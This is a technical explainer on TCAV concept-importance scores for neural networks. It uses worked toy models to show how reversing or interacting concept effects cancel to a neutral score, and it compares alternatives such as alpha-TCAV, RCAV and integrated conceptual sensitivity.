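# Measuring concept importance when effects reverse or depend on other concepts: alternatives to TCAV

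## What TCAV measures and how it is computed

Testing with Concept Activation Vectors (TCAV) measures how a trained neural network's output for a class, such as "zebra", responds to a concept that people can name, such as "striped". Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017) introduced it in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* and tried it mainly on image classifiers. The TCAV score is the fraction of zebra pictures, from 0 to 1, for which a slight increase in "striped" would raise the network's zebra output. The score appeals largely because it is easy to read, but it can be a neutral 0.5 even when a concept matters a lot, if the concept raises the output for some inputs and lowers it for others. Researchers have proposed several alternatives that handle such cases better, and many of them reuse parts of TCAV.

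### From example pictures to a direction

A neural network processes an input in layers, each of which computes a new list of numbers from the previous layer's output. The list a chosen layer computes for an input is the input's activation at that layer, a vector that can have thousands of entries. At the end, the network computes one raw score per class, called a logit, and then converts the logits into probabilities. The classifier labels a photograph "zebra" when the zebra logit is the highest.

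The entries in the middle layers have no names. If the network represents stripes, the information is probably spread over many entries, and nobody knows in advance which ones. TCAV therefore defines a concept through examples. An analyst interested in stripes collects pictures of striped things, which need not come from the network's training data or match any of its class labels. The collection can be small: Kim and colleagues used 30 pictures per concept from an image search engine to show that "arms" mattered for the class "dumbbell", although Li, in *Detecting Concepts*, recommends more than 50.

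The analyst also needs a set of random pictures for contrast. The analyst runs both sets through the network, records their activations at one layer, and fits a linear classifier to tell the two sets apart. The classifier defines a flat boundary in activation space that separates the striped pictures from the random ones as well as it can. The concept activation vector (CAV) is the direction perpendicular to that boundary, pointing towards the striped side and scaled to length 1.

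To compute a concept activation vector, the original code fits a linear support vector machine by default, and logistic regression is also common, according to *On the Variability of Concept Activation Vectors* (Wenkmann and Garreau, 2025). Analysts can also skip the classifier and subtract the average activation of the random pictures from that of the concept pictures, which takes much less computation. Classifiers rarely separate the two groups of pictures perfectly, and *Explaining Explainability* (Nicolson, Schut and colleagues, 2024) reports a usual accuracy of 80–95%.

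### From the direction to a score

The next step measures how the zebra logit reacts when the activation moves a tiny distance along the CAV. Write f(x) for the activation of input x, h for the part of the network that computes the zebra logit from that activation, and v for the CAV. The sensitivity at x is the directional derivative

S(x) = lim (ε→0) [h(f(x) + εv) − h(f(x))] / ε = ∇h(f(x)) · v

The gradient ∇h gives the rate at which the logit changes with each entry of the activation. The dot product of this gradient and the CAV is the sensitivity, which is the slope of the logit in the concept's direction. Li points out that its sign depends only on the angle between the two vectors, and is positive below 90 degrees and negative above.

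The TCAV score then counts signs over all the inputs of the class:

TCAV = (number of zebra inputs with S(x) > 0) / (number of zebra inputs)

In an example with invented numbers, the chosen layer has two entries and the CAV for "striped" is (0.6, 0.8). For one zebra photograph, the gradient of the zebra logit is (0.5, 1.0), so the sensitivity is 0.5 × 0.6 + 1.0 × 0.8 = 1.1. The sensitivities for seven more zebra photographs are 0.9, 0.7, 0.4, 0.3, 0.05, −0.2 and −0.6. Six of the eight values are positive, so the TCAV score is 6/8 = 0.75.

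The photograph at 0.05 counts as much as the one at 1.1 because, as Kim and colleagues noted, the score depends only on the sign of each sensitivity. They added that one could "use a different metric that considers the magnitude of the conceptual sensitivities". Captum's *Concept-based Interpretability*, the documentation of a widely available software library, describes such a metric alongside the sign count. This metric divides the sum of the positive sensitivities by the sum of all the absolute values, which gives 3.45/4.25, or about 0.81, in the invented case. It is still a ratio of positive to total, so it also equals 0.5 whenever the positive and negative amounts are equal.

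*α-TCAV* (Schnoor, Said and colleagues, 2026) gives the usual reading, in which a score near 1 means that the concept mostly raises the model's output for the class, a score near 0 that it mostly lowers it, and a score near 0.5 that its influence is neutral. The paper adds that a sensitivity of exactly zero counts as "not positive", so a concept with no effect at any input scores 0, the same as a concept that always lowers the output.

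### Repeating the run and testing the result

One run is not enough, because the CAV depends on which random pictures the analyst happened to draw. Wenkmann and Garreau warn that a practitioner may get 0.7 in one run and 0.5 in the next. There is a worse problem as well: any two piles of pictures, however meaningless, yield some boundary and therefore some CAV. Kim and colleagues dealt with both by keeping the concept pictures fixed and repeating the procedure with many random sets, typically 500. They then ran a two-sided t-test on the scores, with 0.5 as the null hypothesis:

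t = (mean score − 0.5) / (s / √n)

where s is the standard deviation of the scores and n the number of runs. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that five runs on the eight zebras give 0.75, 0.875, 0.75, 0.625 and 0.875. The mean is 0.775, s is about 0.105, and t comes out near 5.9, which corresponds to a p-value of roughly 0.004. Kim and colleagues divided their significance threshold by two to allow for multiple testing (a Bonferroni correction), so at the customary 5% level the bar is 0.025 and "striped" passes. A mean well below 0.5 would pass too, as evidence that the concept counts against the class.

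In their experiments, the test rejected "dotted" at one layer even though it had a high score for zebras. "Striped" ranked first among the concepts that passed.

Later users run far fewer repetitions. *E-TCAV* (2026) uses 30 CAVs per concept, and Li suggests at least 10 random sets. Both Li and Nicolson et al. also replace the fixed null of 0.5 with the scores of random CAVs, which are trained with a set of random pictures in place of the concept pictures. This seems safer because it doesn't assume that meaningless directions score exactly 0.5 on average for the given class and layer.

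The runs differ only in their random pictures, so the p-value doesn't measure how the result would change with other pictures of stripes or other zebras. With 500 runs and the same spread as in the invented case, a mean of 0.52 would give a t of about 4.3 and pass the test easily, though hardly anyone would call such a concept important. A concept whose true mean is 0.5 should usually fail, whatever the reason for the 0.5.

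Larger random sets do not always stabilize the TCAV score either. Wenkmann and Garreau proved that the variance of the CAV falls in proportion to 1/N, where N is the number of random examples. But in most of their experiments on images, tables, text and image-text models, the variance of the TCAV score stayed roughly constant as N grew. They attribute this to inputs whose sensitivity is close to zero, because a slight change in the CAV can flip the sign of that sensitivity. Averaging over more runs does help, and for a fixed total number of random examples, they recommend many runs with smaller sets over one run with a large set.

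### Why the method caught on

Kim and colleagues designed TCAV with four goals. A user should need little or no expertise in machine learning, and should be able to ask about any concept, including ones nobody thought of during training. The method should work on a trained network without retraining or modifying it. Finally, it should describe a whole class with a single number instead of explaining inputs one at a time.

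The main alternative at the time was the saliency map, which highlights the pixels with the most influence on one prediction. Kim and colleagues showed such maps to 50 people and asked how important the image and a caption printed on it were to the network. People correctly identified the more important of the two 52% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. A concept score does not require this human interpretation, and it scales well. *Probing the Probes* (2025) plots the score of "dog" for all 1,000 classes of a standard image classifier in one chart, with clearly positive values for the dog breeds and values mostly near 50% elsewhere.

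Experts can also use TCAV to find where they disagree with a model. Kim and colleagues tested a model that grades diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease, from 0 to 4. A type of aneurysm that doctors associate with a higher grade had a fairly high TCAV score for grade 1, and the model often mistook grade 1 for grade 2. The doctor they consulted said she would like the model to give that sign less weight.

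A class can have several TCAV scores for the same concept, because each layer has its own CAV and therefore its own score. In a synthetic dataset of coloured shapes, Nicolson and colleagues found that "cross" had a positive influence on a class at one layer and a negative influence at the next, although the classifiers recognised shapes with over 93% accuracy at every layer. They advise computing scores at several layers.

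### Effects that reverse and effects that depend on other concepts

An effect is non-monotonic if it changes sign as the amount of the concept grows. For example, adding salt to soup improves it at first, then makes it worse. Two concepts interact if the effect of one depends on the value of the other, so their combined effect is not the sum of their separate effects. For example, many people like tea with milk or with lemon, but not with both, because lemon curdles milk.

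Reversing effects and dependence on other concepts both matter for TCAV because the sensitivity is a slope at one point. For a network that rated soups, the sensitivity to salt would be positive for a bland soup and negative for an oversalted one. For a network that rated teas, the sensitivity to lemon would be positive or negative depending on the milk. Each of these slopes can be correct, but TCAV counts their signs together, and opposite signs can cancel to a score near 0.5.

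### Encoded, responsive, or causal

People often use "the network uses this concept" for three different claims, and the evidence for one does not establish the others.

The weakest claim is that the network encodes the concept, meaning that someone can read it off the activations. The accuracy of the classifier behind the CAV is evidence only for this claim. An appendix to *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2021) gives an example small enough to check by hand. The network takes three numbers i, j and k, and its hidden layer computes i + j, i + j + k, and k. The output copies the middle value and gives the other two a weight of zero. A classifier or regression trained on the hidden layer (a "probe") can recover i + j perfectly, even though the unit that computes it contributes nothing to the output. *Probing the Probing Paradigm* (2020) found a similar result in larger models, where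 probes could reliably recover linguistic properties that the models could not use for their task. Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, counts this difference between what a probe can recover and what the model uses among the main limitations of probing.

A stronger claim is that the output responds to the concept's direction in the activations, which is what the sensitivity measures. In the three-number network, the slope along the i + j unit is zero everywhere, so the sensitivity is correctly zero (the TCAV score would also be 0, by the rule about zeros, but that would be misleading). The claim is still narrow because it concerns only an infinitesimal step at one layer. The direction may not represent the concept, and the step may lead to an activation that no real photograph produces.

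Most people want to know whether changing the concept in the world would change the output. Testing this requires changing the input, for instance by editing a zebra photograph to make the animal plain brown while keeping everything else the same, and running the network again. This change is large, every layer recomputes, and stripes can affect the output through routes that the CAV does not capture. A positive sensitivity to stripes therefore makes a drop in the zebra logit plausible but doesn't guarantee it.

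Kim and colleagues trained four networks on pictures of zebras, cabs and cucumbers with a caption written into each image, and varied how often a random word replaced the correct caption. They then removed the captions and measured accuracy, which should stay high if a network had learned from the picture and fall if it had learned from the caption. For cabs, accuracy stayed high however often the captions were wrong, and the TCAV score of the picture concept was high too. For cucumbers, accuracy without captions rose as the captions became less reliable, and the score rose with it. This is decent evidence that TCAV can track what happens when the input changes, though the test was small and they describe it as an approximate ground truth. The experiment probably contained no concept whose effect reverses, because a correct caption presumably only ever helps the class it names.

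## How a concept that matters can score as neutral

Cancellation, in which sensitivities of opposite sign offset each other, is hard to demonstrate in a real network because nobody knows the concept's true importance. Three models small enough to work out by hand avoid this problem.

In each model, the chosen layer is an early one with two entries, a and b, each giving the amount of one concept. The rest of the network computes the class logit h from a and b. The CAV for concept a is the direction (1, 0), and the sensitivity to a is the slope of h with respect to a. In a real network the CAV would only approximate the concept, so these models are an easier test of TCAV than real networks are.

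### The peak, the switch and the gate

In the peak model, the logit rises until a reaches 1 and falls after that, like the rating of a soup as the cook adds salt:

h = 1 − (a − 1)²

The slope is 2 − 2a. Suppose the class has four inputs, with a equal to 0, 0.5, 1.5 and 2. Their sensitivities are 2, 1, −1 and −2. Two of the four are positive, so the TCAV score is 0.5, even though a is the only thing that affects the output in this model.

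In the switch model, a and b are each −1 or +1, and

h = ab

A classifier that detects positive reviews could have the logit ab, where a is +1 for "good" and −1 for "bad", and b is −1 if the word "not" comes first and +1 otherwise. The logit is positive for "good" and "not bad", and negative for "bad" and "not good". The slope with respect to a is b, so the sensitivity is 1 for the two phrases without "not" and −1 for the two with it, and the score is 0.5. TCAV normally uses only inputs of the class, but the score is still 0.5 in that case, because the positive phrases are "good", with a sensitivity of 1, and "not bad", with a sensitivity of −1.

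In the gate model, a and b are each 0 or 1, and

h = max(0, 2a + 2b − 3)

This could be a simple zebra detector in which a stands for stripes and b for a horse-shaped body. The logit is 1 if both are present and 0 otherwise. The only input in the class is (1, 1), where the sensitivity is 2, so the score is 1. That is correct but incomplete. A model with h = 2a, which ignores body shape, would also score 1, so the score doesn't show that stripes only count on a horse-shaped animal.

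The gate also causes a problem for inputs outside the class. At (0, 1), a plain horse, the sum 2a + 2b − 3 is −1, where the function is flat, so the sensitivity is 0. Yet adding stripes would raise the logit from 0 to 1.

| Model and inputs | Values of (a, b) | Logit h | Sensitivity to a | TCAV score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peak | a = 0, 0.5, 1.5, 2 | 0, 0.75, 0.75, 0 | 2, 1, −1, −2 | 0.5 |
| Switch, all inputs | (1, 1), (−1, 1), (1, −1), (−1, −1) | 1, −1, −1, 1 | 1, 1, −1, −1 | 0.5 |
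| Switch, class only | (1, 1), (−1, −1) | 1, 1 | 1, −1 | 0.5 |
| Gate, class only | (1, 1) | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Gate, all inputs | (0, 0), (1, 0), (0, 1), (1, 1) | 0, 0, 0, 1 | 0, 0, 0, 2 | 0.25 |

In the last row, three of the four sensitivities are zero. TCAV counts these as "not positive", so the score is 0.25, which would normally mean that stripes mostly lower the output, although in this row they never lower it.

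In *Navigating Neural Space*, Pahde, Dreyer and colleagues (2022) interpret a score near 0.5 as "minimal influence" of the concept on the model's decisions. The peak and the switch are counterexamples. Wenkmann and Garreau describe such a score as showing no consistent effect. Their description is more accurate because an effect can be large without being consistent.

Pahde and colleagues also compute the score differently, over the inputs that contain the concept instead of all inputs of the class. If "contains the concept" means that a is above 1 in the peak model, only the inputs with sensitivities −1 and −2 remain, and the score drops from 0.5 to 0. For the switch, the inputs with a = 1 still have sensitivities of 1 and −1, so the score stays at 0.5.

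Using magnitudes doesn't help either. Captum's ratio of positive to total magnitude is 3/6 for the peak and 2/4 for the switch.

### Why the significance test discards both

For the peak and the switch, the average score over many runs equals the t-test's null value of 0.5, so there is no difference to detect.

In these two models, the score doesn't even vary between runs. Suppose a run produces a tilted CAV, (cos θ, sin θ), instead of (1, 0). The switch's sensitivity becomes b cos θ + a sin θ, which changes sign when both a and b change sign. The four inputs form two pairs whose members differ in the signs of both a and b, so half of the sensitivities are positive at almost any tilt. The score is 0.5 in every run, and t is 0/0. Real data would add a little noise. Five runs might give 0.48, 0.51, 0.50, 0.52 and 0.49, with a mean of exactly 0.50, a t of 0 and a p-value of 1. Running the procedure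 500 times would only estimate the 0.5 more precisely.

Comparing the concept's score with the scores of random CAVs instead of the fixed 0.5, as Nicolson and colleagues do, gives the same result. The calculation with the tilted CAV also applies to random directions, so they too score 0.5 on the switch, and the concept's score is no different from theirs. A permutation test, like the one in the TCAV variant RCAV, has the same weakness whenever it only compares how many effects are positive with how many are negative.

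Analysts use the test as a filter. Kim and colleagues showed results only for CAVs that passed it. This is a sensible protection against meaningless directions, but readers of such a report never see the concepts that failed, so they can't tell which had no effect and which had two opposite effects.

### The penultimate layer

All of these results depend on measuring at an early layer. In many classifiers, only a linear step separates the penultimate layer from the logits. If u is the activation at that layer, the logit is w · u + c, where the weights w and the constant c are the same for every input. The gradient is therefore always w, and the sensitivity is always w · v, where v is the CAV. *E-TCAV* states as a theorem that the TCAV score of a single CAV at such a layer can only be 0 or 1. Because the sensitivity has the same sign for every input, cancellation cannot occur at this layer,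 but an analyst cannot see a reversal or an interaction there either.

The switch shows what happens to the interaction. A network could produce its four outputs with two penultimate units,

u₁ = max(0, a + b) and u₂ = max(0, −a − b), with logit u₁ + u₂ − 1

"Good" gives the activation (2, 0), "not bad" gives (0, 2), and the two negative phrases both give (0, 0). The phrases containing "good" average (1, 0) and those containing "bad" average (0, 1). One can get a CAV for a by subtracting the second average from the first, which gives the direction (1, −1). The gradient of the logit is (1, 1), and its dot product with the CAV is 0, so swapping "bad" for "good" seems to have no effect at this layer.

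In practice, a small error in the CAV would make that zero slightly positive or negative, with the same sign for every input. Each run would then score 0 or 1, more or less by chance, and the average over runs would again be near 0.5.

*E-TCAV* appears to include a real case of this kind of noise. It tests the concept "necktie" in an Inception network (a standard image classifier) that distinguishes blond from non-blond hair. At the last block, 30 CAVs from support vector machines gave the non-blond class a mean score of 0.533 with a standard deviation of 0.507. In the usual Inception design, only averaging and a linear step follow that block, so every run should score 0 or 1. The mean and standard deviation match 16 runs at 1 and 14 runs at 0. The 0.533 therefore came from differences between runs, not from opposite effects cancelling across inputs within a run. With CAVs from differences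 of averages, all 30 runs scored 1.

*E-TCAV* proposes the penultimate layer as a faster substitute for the last few layers, because one dot product replaces a gradient for every input. This cut run time by 13% to 32% in its timings on three image networks. To test the substitute, the paper measures agreement between two layers as 1 minus the average absolute difference between their TCAV scores. The tests covered 28 concepts, with three image networks on four datasets and one text model. The paper reports that agreement was mostly above 0.75 up to four layers before the penultimate one.

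With CAVs from differences of averages, 45 of the 60 agreement values for image networks are above 0.75. Some of this agreement probably follows from the network architecture. In ResNet and Inception, only linear steps separate the last block from the logits, so the scores for this kind of CAV should match apart from sampling differences. Their agreement there is 0.955 to 1. DenseNet has a nonlinear step in between, and its last-layer agreement ranges from 0.200 on a dataset of faces to 0.975 on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. For ResNet on ImageNet, agreement falls to 0.244 five blocks back, so the scores differ by about 0.76 on average.

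Where agreement is close to 1 and the runs are stable, the earlier layers must also have scores near 0 or 1, so those concepts had little cancellation. This is decent evidence that the shortcut works for ordinary concepts in the last block. But the experiments didn't include a concept known to have a reversing effect. An analyst who suspects a reversing effect should measure at an earlier layer, if the concept classifier still works well there.

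### Scores that are neutral because of noise

Near-zero sensitivities can also make a score hover around 0.5, and they keep TCAV scores unstable even after the CAVs have stabilized. Wenkmann and Garreau also proved that the variance of the sensitivity at a fixed input falls at the same 1/N rate as the variance of the CAV, so this instability arises only when TCAV reduces each sensitivity to its sign.

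For large N, the estimated sensitivity at an input is roughly normally distributed around its true value μ, with variance σ²/N for some constant σ. The probability that the estimate is positive is therefore

Φ(√N μ/σ)

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. If μ is 0.1 and σ is 1, this is 84% with 100 examples and 98% with 400. If μ is 0, it is 50% with any number of examples. Inputs near zero also share the same CAV in each run, so their errors are correlated, and using more inputs doesn't necessarily average them out.

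In the peak and switch cases, by contrast, the sensitivities are far from zero. Better CAVs make the sign of each sensitivity more reliable, which keeps the score even closer to 0.5.

Martin (2019), in *Interpretable Machine Learning*, already considered applying a threshold to remove noise from TCAV scores. Schnoor and colleagues replace the hard count with a smooth one. Their score, α-TCAV, is

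TCAV_α = average over inputs of Φ(α S(x))

A strongly positive sensitivity still contributes almost 1 and a strongly negative one almost 0, but a sensitivity near zero contributes about 0.5. The parameter α sets how sharp the transition is. As α grows, the score approaches the ordinary TCAV score, and as α approaches 0, every input's contribution approaches 0.5.

Schnoor and colleagues derive two values for α:

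- α† = √N/σ makes each input's contribution the probability that its true sensitivity is positive, given the estimate and assuming that all true values were equally plausible beforehand.
- α* = (1/σ)√(N/(s − 1)) gives the same expected score as averaging s ordinary TCAV runs that share the N examples between them, but needs only one CAV. The variance is about a third lower than with the averaged runs.

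In the earlier example of eight zebra photographs, suppose noise in the CAV gives each sensitivity a standard deviation of 0.2. Then α† is 1/0.2 = 5. The photograph with a sensitivity of 0.05 contributes Φ(0.25), or about 0.60, whereas the ordinary count gives it 1. The photograph at −0.2 contributes 0.16. The score is 0.71 instead of 0.75. With s = 5, α* is half of α† and the score is 0.69.

In a real class, the noise differs between inputs, so Schnoor and colleagues estimate the covariance matrix Σ of the CAV once and use each input's gradient z to compute its noise, τ = √(zᵀΣz). They then average Φ(κS/τ) over the inputs, where κ = 1 corresponds to α† and κ = 1/√(s − 1) to α*. An input with a zero gradient contributes 0.5.

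Wenkmann and Garreau advise spreading a fixed number of examples over many runs. Schnoor and colleagues object that smaller sets make each CAV noisier, which pulls the average score towards 0.5. In the case above with μ = 0.1, a single CAV trained on all 400 examples gets the sign right 98% of the time, but if the examples are split among four CAVs, each is right only 84% of the time. The objection seems correct for ordinary averaging, and smoothing removes much of the reason to split the examples.

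Smoothing doesn't fix cancellation, however. Φ is symmetric, so Φ(−x) = 1 − Φ(x), and the switch gets

[Φ(α) + Φ(α) + Φ(−α) + Φ(−α)]/4 = 0.5

for every value of α. The same happens to the peak. With α = 1, its four inputs contribute 0.977, 0.841, 0.159 and 0.023, which again average 0.5. The gate does improve. Its three zero sensitivities now count as 0.5 each, so with a large α the score over all four inputs rises from 0.25 to about 0.63, and stripes no longer seem to lower the output.

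The version with separate noise estimates also discards information about the size of effects. In the peak model, the sensitivity and its noise are both proportional to the gradient, so the inputs with sensitivities 2 and 1 get the same value of S/τ. The score measures the certainty of the signs, which can be high even when the effect is tiny.

An experiment on bird photographs is consistent with this. Schnoor and colleagues tested ten attributes in ten species and redrew the CAV 250 times for each setting. Scores with α* had the lowest variance of the four methods they compared, but the ranking of concepts hardly changed when they replaced the ordinary scores with the smooth ones, so a concept that ordinary TCAV ranks as unimportant because of cancellation would probably still rank as unimportant.

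### Looking at the sensitivities themselves

TCAV computes a sensitivity for each input before it counts the signs. An analyst can save these sensitivities to examine the information that the score loses, without running the model again.

Saving the dot products may require a small change to the software. The forum thread *Gradient of activation arrays* quotes a function from Kim's code that computes the dot product of the gradient and the CAV but returns only its sign. According to a comment in the function, the gradient points in the direction that decreases the probability of the class, so anyone who saves the dot products needs to reverse their signs. *CEBaB* (2022), which estimates the effects of concepts on language models, already replaces the TCAV count with each input's sensitivity, squeezed into the range from −1 to 1 with the tanh function.

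The next step is to plot a histogram of the sensitivities. A concept that doesn't matter gives one narrow cluster around zero, while the switch gives two separate clusters, at −1 and 1. Summary numbers can be the same for a concept that matters and one that doesn't. Suppose an irrelevant concept has sensitivities of 0.02, 0.01, −0.01 and −0.02. Its TCAV score is 0.5, its magnitude ratio is 0.5 and its average sensitivity is 0, just like the peak's. But its average absolute sensitivity is 0.015, and the peak's is 1.5.

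What counts as "near zero" depends on the network, because the scale of the activations is arbitrary. Random CAVs provide a useful baseline, even though they were no help in the t-test. In a layer with 1,000 entries, a random direction of length 1 has, on average, a component of only about 0.025 along any given direction. For the peak, a random direction would have an average absolute sensitivity of around 0.04, far below 1.5. CAVs trained on random pictures are not spread evenly over all directions, so the gap in a real network may be smaller. The noise τ from α-TCAV can also be used to check whether a sensitivity differs from zero by more than the error in the CAV. Schnoor and colleagues stress that variation across inputs does not measure that error. A wide histogram from one CAV can reflect real differences between inputs, and only repeated CAVs or an estimate of Σ can show how much of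 the width is noise.

If the histogram has two peaks, the analyst can look for what separates them, for example by splitting the inputs by a second concept. The split can use labels if they exist, or otherwise the position of each activation along the second concept's CAV. In the switch example, splitting the inputs by b gives a TCAV score of 1 for phrases without "not" and 0 for phrases with it. The difference between the two groups' average sensitivities loosely corresponds to the mixed derivative, the rate at which the slope for a changes with b.

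Another way is to split the inputs by the level of the concept. Kim and colleagues sorted pictures by how closely their activations aligned with a CAV. When they sorted pictures of stripes by a "CEO" concept, the top three were all pinstripes. The same sorting can order a class from least to most striped, and plotting sensitivity against that order would show a reversal. In the peak example, inputs with a < 1 score 1 and inputs with a > 1 score 0.

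The two splits are easy to confuse if the analyst only looks at inputs of the class. The positive phrases in the switch are "good", where a and b are both 1, and "not bad", where both are −1. Splitting them by either a or b gives scores of 1 and 0, so the effect looks like it reverses as a grows, when it actually depends on b. Adding the phrases "bad" and "not good" distinguishes the two splits, because a and b differ there. Over all four phrases, a split by b still gives 1 and 0, but a split by a gives 0.5 in both groups. Including inputs from outside the class requires computing some extra gradients, but it's probably worth it whenever the two concepts tend to occur together.

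These splits also depend on the quality of the CAV. If the CAV in the switch model tilts from a towards b by an angle θ, the phrases without "not" have sensitivities of cos θ + sin θ and cos θ − sin θ, which are both positive only while θ is below 45 degrees. Pahde and colleagues inserted known concepts into images and compared CAVs with the true directions. On all three of their controlled datasets, CAVs computed as differences of averages were closer to the true directions than CAVs from support vector machines at every convolutional layer of the network they tested, even though the support vector machines separated the examples better. Nicolson and colleagues add that the CAVs of related concepts can be entangled, in which case a split by the second CAV is partly a split by the first. An analyst who tries twenty candidates for the second concept will also likely find one that seems to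 separate the heaps by luck, so it is safer to confirm the split on inputs that were not used to find it.

Splitting only partly helps with the gate. Over all four inputs, the average sensitivity to stripes is 1 for horse-shaped animals and 0 for the others, which reveals that body shape matters. But the plain horse has a sensitivity of 0 however the inputs are grouped. With b = 1, the logit stays flat until a reaches 0.5, so only a step longer than 0.5 can show that stripes would turn the horse into a zebra.

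## Changing the concept by more than an infinitesimal amount

A slope describes the effect of an infinitely small change, so it can't show what adding stripes would do to the plain horse. Researchers have instead measured the effect of a finite change in three ways: taking one step along the CAV, taking many steps to trace a curve, or summing slopes along a path from a baseline (a reference state that represents the concept's absence). All three need only the trained network and the CAV that TCAV already uses.

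### A single step along the CAV

Pfau, Young and colleagues (2021), in *Robust Semantic Interpretability*, proposed Robust Concept Activation Vectors (RCAV). The analyst adds a step of size α along the CAV to an input's activation, reruns the later layers, and records the change in the class probability:

s(x) = p(f(x) + αv) − p(f(x))

Here p is the part of the network that computes the class probability from the activation. The score for a class is the fraction of its inputs with s(x) ≥ 0, minus 0.5, so it ranges from −0.5 to 0.5, and 0 is neutral. RCAV counts a change of exactly zero as positive, so a concept with no effect at any input gets the highest possible RCAV score but the lowest possible TCAV score.

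The logit can replace the probability in the three small models, because with two classes the logit and the probability move in the same direction. In the peak model, a step of 1 changes the logit by 1 − 2a, which is 1, 0, −2 and −3 for the four inputs. The zero counts as positive, so two of the four changes are positive, the RCAV score is 0, and the effects still cancel. Longer steps change the score but don't improve it. A step of 2 gives −0.25, and a step of 3 gives −0.5 because it leaves every input far past the peak. An analyst who tried only the step of 3 would conclude that the concept always lowers the output.

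In the switch model, the logit is linear in *a* for any fixed *b*, so the change in the logit is the slope times the step size. A step of 1 changes the logit by +1 for "good" and −1 for "not bad", and the score is 0 again. The larger step helps only with the gate, where the plain horse now correctly gets a change of +1.

### RCAV against TCAV on images with known effects

Pfau and colleagues checked the two methods against a concept's actual effect on each prediction. They measured this effect by changing the concept in the image itself, running the network again, and taking the difference in its output.

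Their first test used CAMELYON16, a collection of microscope images of lymph nodes. They increased the contrast of only the cancerous tissue, so a network could learn to treat high contrast as a sign of cancer. They then changed the contrast of each test image by 3%, which is almost invisible, and checked whether each method correctly ranked the images by sensitivity. Kendall's tau, which is 1 for identical rankings and 0 for unrelated ones, was 0.85 for RCAV and −0.09 for TCAV. RCAV ordered 92% of pairs of images correctly and TCAV 45%, slightly below the 50% expected by chance.

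The second test, Textured Fashion MNIST, used small pictures of patterned clothing. T-shirts had spirals during training, and the ground truth came from blending in other patterns, such as a zigzag at 10%. RCAV ordered 64% of pairs correctly and TCAV 53%.

Pfau and colleagues attribute TCAV's poor ranking to its use of a linear approximation, but results in their appendix suggest that step size explains little of the gap. With a step a hundred times smaller than usual, RCAV still ordered 81% of pairs correctly. Between step sizes of 0.1 and 10, the average change in probability also grew about tenfold with each tenfold increase in the step, as it would if the response were linear. If the response is that close to linear, its slope should rank the images well too. TCAV's 45% also comes from a single early layer. At three later layers, it ordered 68–70% of pairs correctly, against 83–91% for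 RCAV.

Part of the gap may come from the choice of output. The ground truth is a change in probability, which RCAV also measures, while TCAV normally uses the logit. With two classes, the slope of the probability is p(1 − p) times the slope of the logit difference. That factor is 0.25 when p = 0.5 and about 0.01 when p = 0.99, so two images with the same logit slope can differ 25-fold in probability slope. Pfau and colleagues also describe their TCAV score as a cosine similarity, which would discard the length of the gradient. Comparing RCAV with the plain slope of the probability would have shown how much the finite step contributes. The contrast changed by only 3%, so the test does not cover effects that reverse over a larger range.

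The weaker result on clothing has a different cause. Pfau and colleagues measured how far each activation moved when they changed the image, then calculated how well a single direction could reproduce all these movements, with 100% being perfect. The scores were 24–44% for the textures, depending on the layer, and 37–84% for the contrast. RCAV found the texture effect at only two layers. If a texture moves the activations of different images in different directions, a longer step along one CAV cannot help much.

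### Testing against shuffled labels

RCAV also replaces TCAV's t-test with a permutation test. The analyst shuffles the concept labels among the example pictures, trains a CAV on the shuffled labels, and computes its score, repeating this up to 500 times. The p-value is the share of shuffled scores at least as far from 0 as the real score. The analyst can stop early once enough shuffled scores are that far from 0 to rule out significance.

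As negative controls, Pfau and colleagues paired colours with aprons and textures with great white sharks, ImageNet classes that seemed unrelated to those concepts. After correction for multiple testing, RCAV found a significant effect in 0% of cases and TCAV in 100%. Before correction, RCAV's rates were 5% for colour and 13% for texture. These percentages come from few tests. If the tests covered the five layers, four colours and three textures that the paper mentions, 5% and 13% would be 1 case in 20 and 2 in 15. The controls are also valid only if the network ignores these concepts, which is not certain.

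Most of the improvement comes from the permutation test rather than the larger step. On the shark textures, before correction, replacing the t-test with the permutation test cut RCAV's rate from 93% to 13% and TCAV's from 100% to 60%. Pfau and colleagues explain that the t-test underestimates how much the scores of meaningless directions vary. Analysts can therefore improve ordinary TCAV considerably by using the permutation test.

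Besides missing cancellation, the permutation test also fails when the rest of the network is linear, because every direction then has a score of exactly 0.5 or −0.5. The shuffled scores are as far from 0 as the real score, so the p-value is 1 for every concept, no matter how important it is.

### Drawing the whole curve

With a response curve, the analyst doesn't have to choose a single step size. The analyst repeats the calculation for a range of α, including negative values, and plots the output against α, with one line for each input and another for the average.

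In the peak model, each input's curve is an upside-down parabola. The average over the four inputs is 0.375 − α², which has a slope of zero at α = 0 but falls by 1 when α reaches 1 or −1. The effect is therefore visible in the average curve but not in the average slope. In the switch model, the average curve is flat, and the effect is visible only in the individual lines, one of which rises with α while the other falls.

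Redrawing the curves with the total amount of the concept on the horizontal axis (the input's own position along the CAV plus α) separates a reversal from an interaction. The four peak curves then lie on top of each other, because the logit depends only on a. The switch curves form two straight lines that cross, because the logit also depends on b. This method works even when the analyst has only inputs of the class, "good" and "not bad", whereas splitting the slopes could not separate the two cases with those inputs alone.

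This method requires one run of the later layers for each input and each value of α, so nine values on 200 inputs take 1,800 partial runs, with no gradients. The analyst also has to choose the range. A sensible range runs from the lowest to the highest position along the CAV that real inputs reach, because a raw α of 10 can be a small step at one layer and a large one at another. Pfau and colleagues instead suggest choosing a step that changes probabilities by 0.001 to 0.1, which keeps the step modest but doesn't relate it to how much the concept varies in practice.

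### Adding up slopes from a baseline

Instead of stepping away from the input, one can ask how the input got its output in the first place. Schrouff, Baur and colleagues (2021), in *Best of both worlds*, combined TCAV with integrated gradients, a method that adds up gradients along a straight path from a baseline to the input. Write f₀ for the activation of the baseline. Their integrated conceptual sensitivity (ICS) is

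ICS(x) = [(f(x) − f₀) · v] × ∫₀¹ ∇h(f₀ + t(f(x) − f₀)) · v dt

The first factor measures how far the input lies from the baseline along the CAV. The integral is the average slope along the CAV over the path. Schrouff and colleagues use the class probability for h, approximate the integral with 50 points, and average the result over inputs, keeping its magnitude as well as its sign.

In the peak model with a baseline of a = 0, ICS is h(a) − h(0), which gives 0, 0.75, 0.75 and 0 for the four inputs. The average is 0.375, so the concept no longer looks neutral. But the input at a = 2 scores 0 because the logit rises by 1 along the path and then falls by 1, so the cancellation now happens within a single path instead of between inputs. With a baseline of a = 1, the four values become −1, −0.25, −0.25 and −1, and the same concept seems to lower the logit for every input.

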